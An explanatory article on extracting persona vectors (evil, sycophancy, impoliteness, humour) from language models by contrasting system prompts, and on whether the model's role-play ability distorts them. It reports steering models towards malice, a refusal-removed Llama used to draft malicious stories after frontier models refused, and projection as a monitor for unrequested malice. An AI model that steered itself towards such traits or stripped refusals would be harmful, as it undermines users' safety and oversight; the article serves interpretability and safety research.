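# How a model's role-play ability limits contrastive extraction of concept directions

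## How contrasting prompts produce a concept direction

Contrastive extraction is a technique for finding how a large language model represents a concept such as honesty, altruism or malice. A researcher records the model's internal activity in two conditions that differ in the concept, averages the recordings for each condition, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector that researchers use to measure how strongly the concept is present in new text, and to push the model's behaviour towards the concept or away from it.

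*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this method that many later papers reuse. The researcher tells the model to be evil, then tells it to be good, and compares its internal activations. The resulting vector therefore depends on how the model plays each role. Some models play an evil character badly, and some refuse to play one at all. Even when a model plays the character well, it is unclear whether the vector represents evil or acting. This matters particularly for safety work, because a vector extracted from malice the model was told to act out may or may not detect malice that nobody requested.

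### Activations and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and "activation" here means its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to predict the next token. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) worked partly with GPT-2-XL in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Its residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token. Qwen 2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B has 80.

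A concept direction is a vector in this same space that researchers use to represent a concept. It is usually called a persona vector if the concept is a character trait and the contrast comes from opposite system prompts. Researchers who use this approach assume that becoming "more evil", for example, corresponds to moving along a straight line. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for hundreds of character types. They call the assumption "likely flawed" for a model's default persona, though they still got useful results with it.

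### The pipeline, with "evil" as the trait

The process starts with a trait name and a short description. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026), for example, defines evil roughly as actively trying to harm or manipulate people out of malice. A strong language model then uses the description to generate the other materials. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026), these are five pairs of contrasting system prompts, forty questions, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector, and the other half are held out to test it.

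A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. One half of each pair is the eliciting prompt, which tells the model to show the trait. In the set that Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used, it tells the model that its responses should show evil intentions and concentrate on hurting people. The other half, the suppressing prompt, asks for the opposite, which they label "good". (So the second condition is a part too, just one that sits much closer to how a chat model behaves anyway.)

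The model then answers questions that mention no trait. A standard one asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash in it. Under the eliciting prompt, a model that plays along might advise keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet, while under the suppressing prompt it advises returning everything. Because the question is the same, the systematic difference between the answers must come from the system prompt. Combining twenty questions with five phrasings of the instruction gives 100 responses for each side of the contrast.

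Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to change this step because they studied base models, which have learned only to continue text and do not reliably follow system prompts. They replaced the instruction with a third-person description of a malicious man named Alex, and the question with an unfinished sentence about what happens if Alex finds the wallet. The rest of their pipeline follows the original.

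Another model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. In the version by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the trait judge can also return the word REFUSAL. Responses are kept if they score at least 50 on both scales. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, apply the trait cutoff to pairs, keeping a pair only if the response to the eliciting prompt scores at least 50 and the response to the suppressing prompt scores below 50.

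Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the judge with two human raters and found 91% agreement with each. But every comparison paired a response the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so the test covers easy cases and provides little evidence about responses near the cutoff. They also replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got nearly the same vectors, which is more reassuring. For each trait, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.93 or higher, where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated.

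For each surviving response, the researcher records the residual stream at every response token and averages over those tokens, which gives one vector per layer. Wu and Henriksson also computed averages over the prompt tokens, but used the response averages in their experiments. The response averages therefore capture the model's state while it is producing or processing lines in character.

The last step is the subtraction. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, slightly simplified, it is

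$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $D^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set of responses that do not, $|D^+|$ and $|D^-|$ are the sizes of these sets, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of response $x$. The vector $v_\ell$ points from good answers towards evil ones. Each layer has its own vector, and researchers normally pick a single layer. Feng and colleagues choose the layer where steering works best, while Wu and Henriksson use a fixed layer about halfway up the model.

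### Steering and projection

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, $h_\ell$ is now the activation at a single token, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. The size of the push also depends on the length of $v_\ell$, which depends on how far apart the average activations of the two sets of responses are. If weak role-play brings those averages closer together, $v_\ell$ is shorter and the same $\alpha$ has a smaller effect.

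Moskvoretskii and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert v_\ell\rVert$ is the length of the vector and $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, so $c$ gives the size of the push as a fraction of the average activation length. For evil in the base model OLMo-3-7B, $c$ is 0.5, which is a large push.

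A weak steering result can have more than one cause. Working with Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, Feng and colleagues raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 with $\alpha = 2$, but the score for self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute the smaller increase to safety training, which may well be right. But the model may also have role-played self-interest poorly during extraction and so produced a poor vector. The steering scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

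The same vector can also serve for measurement. Sun and Zhang compute the projection

$$s = \langle a_\ell, v_\ell\rangle$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ averaged over the tokens of the response under examination, and the angle brackets mean the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A higher $s$ means that the activation lies further in the direction of the trait. Nothing in the model's behaviour changes, so researchers can use projection for monitoring. *Neural Transparency* (2025) contains a simple check of the idea. Its system prompts called for a trait at five levels of intensity, and the resulting persona scores rose roughly in line with the level.

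Lu and colleagues computed an "Assistant Axis" for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by subtracting the average activation across many acted roles from the average in the model's default mode. They then tracked projections onto this axis through whole conversations with simulated users. The projections stayed in the default range when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though nobody had assigned the model a role.

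### Earlier contrastive methods

Methods that subtract activations predate persona vectors, and the earlier ones did not require the model to generate text. Turner and colleagues' activation addition runs a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over many pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but each has a different answer letter already appended, so Llama 2 does not choose the answer. The activations come from the position of that letter.

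*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) mostly replaces the average with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of difference vectors varies most. Its template for concepts contains a text and a question about how much of the concept is in that text, so the model again only has to read. Its template for functions such as honesty contains an instruction to behave in a certain way, followed by an existing output that is fed in token by token. The model is given a role but doesn't have to write the response. Of all these methods, only the persona-vector pipeline requires the model to write a convincing response in character.

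### Competence and willingness

Role-play ability includes both the model's competence at portraying a trait and its willingness to do so. It affects the pipeline when the model writes its responses. The judge filter then selects which responses to keep, and the averaging and subtraction steps use whatever passes, so the resulting concept direction depends on those responses.

Base models have not yet been trained to refuse, so experiments on them test competence almost in isolation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the pipeline on successive snapshots from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. They could not build vectors from the earliest snapshots because the text was incoherent or failed to show the trait. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Evil emerged early, but humour, which takes more linguistic skill, had barely emerged by the end.

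A model that can write the examples may still refuse to. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refuses to produce the evil examples if the system prompt contains the word "evil". $D^+$ is then empty, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports treating the two as separate. They told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it moderately away from its default persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The steering taught the model nothing, so the capacity to play Alex Carter must have been there already. (The separation is not perfectly clean, because stronger steering made the character talk like a mystic. The intervention changed the performance along with the readiness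 to give one.)

The usual statistic is the pass rate, the share of responses to the eliciting prompt that the judge accepts as showing the trait. It mixes the two components because a poorly played villain lowers it just as a refusal does. Lu and colleagues' judge likewise has a single label, "no role-playing", for refusals and other failures to take on the role. The separate REFUSAL output is an improvement, but it catches only clear refusals. A model that, out of caution, plays a villain as only mildly grumpy gets a low score and appears unable to play the role.

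Filtering removes failed role-play but also makes the remaining sample selective. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each role and required only ten to remain in a category. They also separated "fully" from "somewhat" role-playing responses, so one role could yield two vectors, depending on how completely the model played it.

### What remains after the subtraction

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses share, such as the question topics or the use of English, and keeps whatever differs between them on average. Panickssery and colleagues argue that their pairs isolate the target behaviour because only the answer letter varies. In the persona pipeline, the system prompt and nearly every word of the response vary.

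Suppose, as a simplification, that the contributions to an activation just add up. Then

$$v_\ell = \Delta_{\text{concept}} + \Delta_{\text{performance}} + \Delta_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the difference in what the model represents about malice, the second is the difference between playing an unusual character and playing an ordinary one, and the third covers differences in vocabulary, tone and similar features. The researcher can measure only their sum. Collecting more responses makes that measurement less noisy but doesn't separate the terms, because all three change together whenever the system prompt changes.

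There is reason to think the second and third terms are not negligible. Lu and colleagues compared the vectors for their roles and found that, in all three models, the main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default assistant. An evil character and a helpful one plausibly sit at different points on that axis, regardless of how the model represents evil itself.

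In Sun and Zhang's tests of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, prompts for altruism raised the projection, but prompts for selfishness left it about where it was with no prompt. In a game of dividing $100, steering towards altruism raised the model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55, but strong steering in the opposite direction also made it somewhat more generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not lie on one line. If the first explanation is right, only the prompts for altruism moved the model much, and the vector runs from its ordinary behaviour to the altruism it shows when asked.

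Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B in three formats, having the model continue a character description, a dialogue or a story. All three vectors steered the model towards evil text, yet the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. Changing the format changed the vector much more than changing the judge had. Stories and dialogues also differ as texts, so the low similarity is not due to role-play alone. Still, it makes it hard to speak of a single evil direction in this model. We also cannot tell from the formula whether the subtraction isolates the model's concept of evil, its way of playing an evil character, or some mixture that shifts with the model and the prompt.

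## The view that role-play is only a precondition

On one view, a model needs only enough role-play ability to produce the responses that contrastive extraction requires. If it cannot write in a malicious character's voice, the researcher has no malicious responses to average over. But once enough responses pass the judge filter, subtracting the average activations recovers the model's own representation of malice, and more skilful role-play would not make that representation stronger or more accurate.

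Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a theory that would make this plausible. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some model of what those people want and believe. Later training picks out one character, the assistant, and refines it. They compare the model to an author. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have been unable to write the character any better. They attribute many of the odd mistakes chatbots make to this kind of limited ability. By the same reasoning, a model may write a villain clumsily even if its representation of villainy is sound.

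They also cite evidence that representations outlast changes in behaviour. For instance, the Assistant Axis exists in base models too, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. They caution, however, that representations surviving from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones formed later, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of them.

There is a statistical argument as well. Suppose the researcher generates $N$ responses to the eliciting prompt and a share $p$ of them passes the filter. Then, roughly,

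$$\bar h^{+} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{pass}] \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation over the responses that pass, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{pass}]$ is the value that this average would approach with unlimited responses, and $\sigma$ is the spread between responses. The pass rate $p$ appears only in the error term. If it falls from 72% to 14%, the error a little more than doubles, but the average still estimates the same thing. This works only if the responses that pass for a poor actor resemble the ones that pass for a good actor, and most of the dispute comes down to that assumption.

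### Evidence from pretraining snapshots

Finished models of different ability also differ in size, data and safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of role-play ability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided most of this problem by following a single base model, OLMo-3-7B, through its pretraining. Because a base model has had no refusal training, an early snapshot that fails to produce an evil response probably can't write one. The Alex prompts also help rule out refusal, because they don't ask the model itself to be malicious.

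The separation of competence from willingness is incomplete. Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model, also lists instruction-following examples as about 6% of the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining, a short phase after the main pretraining run. The last two snapshots had therefore already been trained on some assistant-style data.

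The experiment used 17 snapshots taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training, including nine from the first 100 billion. The four traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. In the humour prompts, for example, Alex looks for the joke in everything, while in the contrasting prompts he regards humour as a distraction. The researchers extracted a vector from each snapshot and used it to steer that snapshot on 20 new prompts without character descriptions, generating ten continuations per prompt. The steering effect is the rise in the judge's trait score compared with no steering.

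Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not build any vectors at 4.2 billion tokens because the model's text was incoherent. At 8.4 billion, the text for evil and humour was coherent but did not show the trait, while the text for sycophancy and impoliteness was still incoherent. Extraction worked for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness at 12.6 billion tokens (the 0.22% mark). For humour, it first worked at 21 billion, failed at 38 billion, and later worked again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil can be extracted early because it is common and simple in web text.

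Even the early vectors had visible effects. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that Alex would make things nobody else could produce. The steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge scored that continuation 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

The table gives the steering effects of the first and last vectors from pretraining, both on the snapshot each came from and on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the finished chat model.

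| Trait | First vector (tokens) | First vector, own snapshot | Last vector, own snapshot | First vector, Instruct | Last vector, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +16.5 | +0.1 | +11.3 |
| Sycophancy | 12.6 billion | +12.1 | +16.2 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| Impoliteness | 12.6 billion | +16.9 | +38.1 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Humour | 21.0 billion | +1.2 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the pass rate generally rose during pretraining, but the steering effect did not follow it closely. Vectors from snapshots with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later snapshots. They conclude that the pass rate is a prerequisite for measuring a persona vector but does not indicate how strong the vector is.

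Evil fits this conclusion best, since its largest effect, +20.4, came at 29 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the way through pretraining. Impoliteness fits less well because its effect more than doubled between the first vector and the last. Sycophancy is too erratic to support either side. Its effect reached +42.5 at 415 billion tokens, and it fell from +36.2 to +16.2 between the last two snapshots, which are very close together in training. Swings of that size make "as strongly as later ones" a fairly loose claim.

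Humour was the hardest trait to perform and had the weakest steering, as we'd expect if role-play skill mattered. But the researchers steered humour at a different layer and with a smaller push than the other traits, so the comparison isn't fair. When they repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual base model, steering towards humour worked better than in OLMo, even though pass rates for humour were very low until the final snapshots. This result counts in favour of the precondition view.

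The rescaled steering formula cancels differences in vector length, including any that weak role-play causes. Rescaling was reasonable because the typical length of activations changes a lot over pretraining, but it means the experiment can only test whether the vector points in a useful direction. The experiment leaves open whether the vector's length grows with role-play ability.

At five snapshots the researchers also steered with random vectors, and with vectors built from the same responses after randomly swapping the "evil" and "good" labels. Neither kind raised the trait scores much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. So the effect depends on the labels. But shuffling them removes the differences in concept, performance and text together, so these controls don't show which difference produces the effect.

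Vectors extracted from very early snapshots are especially likely to reflect vocabulary rather than the concept itself. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes emotion vectors in a Gemma base model, also made by subtracting averages. Most of their geometry was present before the first transformer layer, when the model has only looked up a vector for each token. If something similar holds for evil in OLMo, a vector from an early snapshot could steer towards words like "kill" without representing much about malice.

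### The same character in three kinds of text

A cleaner comparison holds the model fixed and varies only the prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from OLMo at the end of pretraining, using three prompt formats. The description format is the standard one with Alex. In the dialogue format, the model sees a few example exchanges in which Alex gives malicious advice, then writes his next line. In the narration format, it reads example stories and continues a new one. Frontier models routinely refused to write the malicious stories, so the researchers drafted them with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed, then edited them by hand.

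The model's pass rate for playing the part was 72% in description, 28% in narration and 14% in dialogue. Yet the vectors from all three formats steered the model towards evil, both in their own format and in the others. The columns below give the format of the test prompts, and the "combined" vector was made from the pooled responses of all three formats.

| Vector extracted from | Description | Dialogue | Narration | Average |
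|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 | +9.9 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 | +12.2 |
| Combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 | +12.4 |

This is probably the best evidence for the precondition view. The pass rate varies fivefold while the model's weights stay the same, yet the average effect stays between about 10 and 13 points. One cell, the dialogue vector tested on narration, is not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue vector moved from last place to first. Evidently, a vector can be effective even when the pass rate is low.

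It is less clear that the three vectors represent the same thing. They have low cosine similarities to one another and produce somewhat different villains. With all three, the most common kind of evil was harm as a means to some other end. But the description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, and the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little cruelty for its own sake.

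The replication on Apertus-8B adds to the doubt, because the best vector for each test format was the one extracted from that format. On dialogues, for example, the dialogue vector scored 18.6, against 14.5 for the description vector and 11.1 for the narration vector. In OLMo, this held only for the description format. The Apertus vectors seem to contain something about the kind of text as well as the trait, which counts against the view that the subtraction recovers one underlying representation of evil.

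### Transfer to the finished chat models

If pretraining creates the representation and later training only changes how readily the model expresses it, a vector from the base model should still work on the chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on three successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. The first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The third, Instruct, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

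Vectors from late in pretraining did transfer. The last evil vector raised the score by 24.0 points in the supervised fine-tuned model, 12.6 in the DPO model and 11.3 in the Instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions rather than creating them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) similarly describes a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B that is readable before post-training. It does not attribute the direction strictly to pretraining, because modern pretraining data may include text written by safety-trained models.

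The claim that early vectors also survive is much weaker. The first evil vector moved its own snapshot by 9.7 points but moved Instruct by only 0.09, a statistically significant but negligible effect. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on Instruct until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Sycophancy was the only trait whose earliest vector had a noticeable effect on Instruct, at +4.7.

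The vector's direction also changes a great deal during training. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors is about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, though that is still far enough above 0 to show that they share something. Neighbouring snapshots have similar vectors, and most of the movement happens early, which looks like gradual refinement of a single direction. But training also changes how the network lays out information in the residual stream, so the cosine could fall because the concept itself changed or only because its coordinates moved.

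The cause of the drop at DPO is uncertain. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute it to preference training against harmful content, but DPO may instead have made the model harder to steer in any direction. When they applied the last base-model vector to the versions before and after DPO, the effect fell for all four traits. Even the effect for humour, which is not harmful, fell by half, from +6.4 to +3.2. The overall safety score in *Olmo 3* also barely changed at this stage, going from 89.5 to 89.9.

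A model may still represent impoliteness when extraction from it works poorly. After supervised fine-tuning on polite examples, a freshly extracted impoliteness vector raised the score by 2.5 points, which was not significant. The last vector from the base model raised it by 20.0 in the same fine-tuned model. The layer and steering strength differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Apparently the fine-tuned model could still be made rude through its activations, even though its own attempts at rudeness gave a poor vector. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that when the standard procedure could not extract a direction from a model, a vector from a related fine-tuned variant could recover it.

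Such cases support half of the precondition view, because they suggest that a usable direction can exist in a model that performs the trait badly. They also undermine the other half, that passing the filter is enough to produce a good vector, because the impoliteness vector had passed and was still weak.

A freshly extracted evil vector had an effect of +32.3 after supervised fine-tuning, about twice the effect in the final base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that extraction is easier in a model that follows instructions. If so, better role-play produces stronger vectors even well above the minimum, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that role-play is only a precondition. But their explanation may be wrong. The unchanged base-model vector also had a larger effect on the fine-tuned model (+24.0) than on the base model (+16.5), so much of the increase may come from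 the model being steered, or from the different prompts and slightly stronger steering used for it.

The general pattern held on Apertus-8B, where sycophancy and impoliteness vectors from late in pretraining moved the chat model by almost 30 points. The evil vectors transferred poorly, and none moved the chat model by more than about 9 points. Extraction already worked at the earliest available Apertus snapshot, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so the replication cannot confirm how early the vectors first appear.

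### What the filter selects

The statistical argument for the precondition view assumed that passing responses are alike whichever model produces them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues collected some evidence on this by sorting the evil responses used for extraction into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. The mix of types was fairly stable, with wounded pride and ideals rare throughout, but sadism became more common early in pretraining in both OLMo and Apertus. Among OLMo's sycophantic responses, avoiding a direct challenge to someone's problematic views became steadily less common.

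So the responses that pass do change as the model improves. In the notation above, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{pass}]$ itself changes, and no number of extra responses would correct for that. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret the changes as different versions of the persona. They could mean that the model's concept of evil develops during training. They could also mean that the concept stays put while the model becomes able to write cruelty convincingly enough for the judge. (The human check on the sorting was small, with only two confirmed examples of wounded pride, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.)

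The outcome measure has a related problem, since steering counts as successful only if the steered model writes text that shows the trait. A snapshot that can't tell a joke when prompted will probably not tell one when steered, however good the vector. Weak steering at an early snapshot could therefore mean that the vector is bad or that the model can't yet write text that shows the trait. This is part of a wider difficulty with using steering as evidence.

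Applying vectors from different snapshots to one capable model avoids this, because the same model writes every response. In Apertus, evil vectors from the first 2.1 trillion tokens raised the final base model's evil score by 2 to 7 points, and later ones raised it by 7 to 20. Sycophancy vectors from the same early period raised the sycophancy score by 15 to 19 points, and the last one raised it by 26. Later vectors therefore tend to work better on a fixed target, most clearly for evil. But later snapshots also resemble the target more closely in every other way, so the improvement may be unrelated to role-play ability.

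Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs fluent text, but argue that this makes their emergence times conservative. A persona representation may exist before the model can write well enough to reveal it, so 0.22% is the latest point at which the first vectors could have formed. They are right about the timing, but the same possibility makes the precondition view hard to refute with this method, because a failed extraction can always mean that the representation existed but the method could not extract it.

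Testing for a hidden early representation requires a method that doesn't depend on the model's own writing. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method on pretraining snapshots of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model read short scenarios about different emotions, and the researchers extracted a direction from its activations at the last token of each prompt. Before 48% of pretraining, the anger directions looked like noise. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68%, although the model could already express anger when prompted to.

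That result separates acting from steering, as we would expect on the precondition view, but it gives no sign that the model represented a trait before it could express it in writing. The two studies are hard to compare because She and colleagues used a different model and different traits, lightly fine-tuned every snapshot on dialogue before testing it, and used principal component analysis instead of subtracting averages. They also steered every snapshot with the same strength, without adjusting for changes in the length of the activation vectors. Nobody has yet run a reading-based extraction on the early OLMo snapshots where the persona-vector pipeline failed, which would be the most direct test of the reply.

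## The view that the direction records the performance

The opposing view is that the performance term in the subtraction is large enough to matter. Usually only the eliciting prompt asks a chat model to stop behaving like a helpful assistant, so the vector would contain malice, acting, the effects of following an odd instruction, and traces of any refusals. Role-play ability would matter well beyond the minimum because the researcher would be recording the performance too.

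### An uneven contrast

The prompts show this imbalance. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits as well as for roles, and their template for generating trait prompts uses impoliteness as its example. The eliciting prompt tells the model to be impolite or harsh and not to soften its language. The suppressing prompt tells it to remain polite and respectful, which a chat model does anyway. Other pairs aren't opposites. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) contrasts "Respond like a strategic planner", which assigns a character, with "Do not plan or outline", which forbids an activity.

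For traits the assistant already has, the imbalance is reversed. Prompting it to be calm changes little, while prompting it not to be calm requires unusual behaviour. If persona vectors contain a general departure from the assistant, vectors for assistant-like traits should point towards the default persona and vectors for other traits should point away from it. Lu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Transparent, grounded and flexible lay towards the assistant end of their Assistant Axis, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic lay towards the other end. The main axis of variation among the trait vectors ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. But the assistant really is calm and methodical, so a calmness vector that recorded no acting would also point towards the default persona.

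Zeng and colleagues found a related asymmetry when they steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering most increased traits that the default assistant mostly avoids, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Nine traits of agents carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average. A general push away from the default would produce this pattern, but those nine traits also had less room to rise because they already scored at least 70 without steering, which would produce it too.

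They also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once. Among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait by default, 40 failed for both traits, meaning that each trait scored more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. None of the 51 pairs containing a default trait failed in this way. If every vector for a non-default trait also pushes the model away from the assistant, adding two of them doubles that push, which could explain the failures. Another possible explanation is that any two vectors that change the text a lot tend to interfere with each other.

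### A worked example with three axes

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and describe no real model. Suppose an activation has only three coordinates, at right angles to one another: the concept (malice), acting and refusal. A convincing performance of an evil character is (1, 1, 0), a refusal is (0, 0, 1), and a response to the suppressing prompt is (0, 0, 0). If a share $p$ of the responses to the eliciting prompt perform and the rest refuse, the direction is

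$$v = p\,(1,1,0) + (1-p)\,(0,0,1) - (0,0,0) = (p,\; p,\; 1-p)$$

and its cosine similarity with the concept axis is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

The last two columns of the table give the projections of two new responses onto the direction. In the first, at (0, 1, 0), the model plays a harmless pirate, so the response contains acting but no malice. The second, at (1, 0, 0), contains malice that nobody requested.

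| Case | Direction | Cosine with concept | Harmless pirate | Unrequested malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses perform ($p=1$) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Half refuse ($p=0.5$) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four in five refuse ($p=0.2$) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Four in five refuse, refusals filtered out | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak performance, no refusals | (0.3, 1, 0) | 0.29 | 1 | 0.3 |
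| Both prompts demand acting | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Even if the model never refuses, the direction lies halfway between malice and acting, and the harmless pirate scores as high as the real malice. When four in five responses are refusals, the direction mostly measures refusal. A polite refusal to help with a burglary would then score 0.8, four times as high as malice. (At $p=0$, which is where gpt-oss-20b stood for "evil", the unfiltered direction would be refusal and nothing else.)

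The judge filter removes the refusals and brings the cosine back to 0.71, but it leaves a smaller sample. The acting component remains because every response that passes the filter contains it.

A weak performance does more damage than occasional refusals. A model that adopts a villain's voice but only hints at malice might produce (0.3, 1, 0), and the pirate would then score more than three times as high as real malice. A strict judge would reject such responses, but a judge that accepts anything above 50 may let many through. On the precondition view, poor acting reduces the number of usable samples, but in this example it changes the direction itself.

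The last row suggests a remedy. If the suppressing prompt also assigns a character, such as a saintly one at (−1, 1, 0), the subtraction gives (2, 0, 0) and the acting cancels. The prompts that Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote for base models come close to this, since they describe a man called Alex in both the malicious and the kind versions. The resulting vectors still steered text towards evil, so a persona vector must contain more than acting. However, the cancellation is unlikely to be exact, because a malicious Alex is a more unusual character than a kind one.

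Cosines in three dimensions can also be misleading. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so a direction with a cosine of 0.24 to malice would still look strongly related to it and might well steer the model towards it.

Real traits also don't lie on independent axes. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), steering a Llama or Mistral model along one personality trait changed other traits even after the researchers removed the linear overlap between the vectors. An evil vector might therefore still produce some acting after an "acting direction" is subtracted from it. The example also omits differences in wording and topic. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) warns that collapsing many contrasts into one vector risks confusing the trait with features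 of the dataset, and represents each persona with several dimensions instead.

### Evidence for a separate acting component

The example assumes that a model represents acting separately from whatever it is acting. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found evidence of this in Gemma 3 4B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable. The researchers compared the default assistant with story writing and with four assigned characters, none of them malicious: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

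*The Assistant in Disguise* describes a small set of features called "Immersive Simulation Mode". According to the summary, one of these features fires in 4.3% of assistant samples, but in 97.5% to 100% of samples for stories and for three of the four characters. It fires in only 45% of samples for the fourth, an English teacher, and the summary's explanation is that she speaks much like the assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature fires in about 0% of assistant samples and at least 99.8% of role-play and story samples.

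Steering against the Gemma feature made the acting worse without removing the role. Before steering, the model played an elven archivist who adjusted her spectacles, smoothed her velvet robe and introduced herself at length. After steering, the archivist opened with "Okay, hello!" and said who she was. So these two small models have a component of acting that doesn't depend on any particular trait. But the prompts assigned characters, not traits, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this component is in an evil vector.

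Features tied to the assistant's own traits and nature also remain partly active during role-play. On average, they fired in 83% of Gemma's assistant samples, 51% of its role-play samples and 2% of its stories. A chat model playing a villain is probably still partly the assistant, whereas a villain in a story it writes is not. This is a reason to expect the two ways of eliciting malice to produce different vectors.

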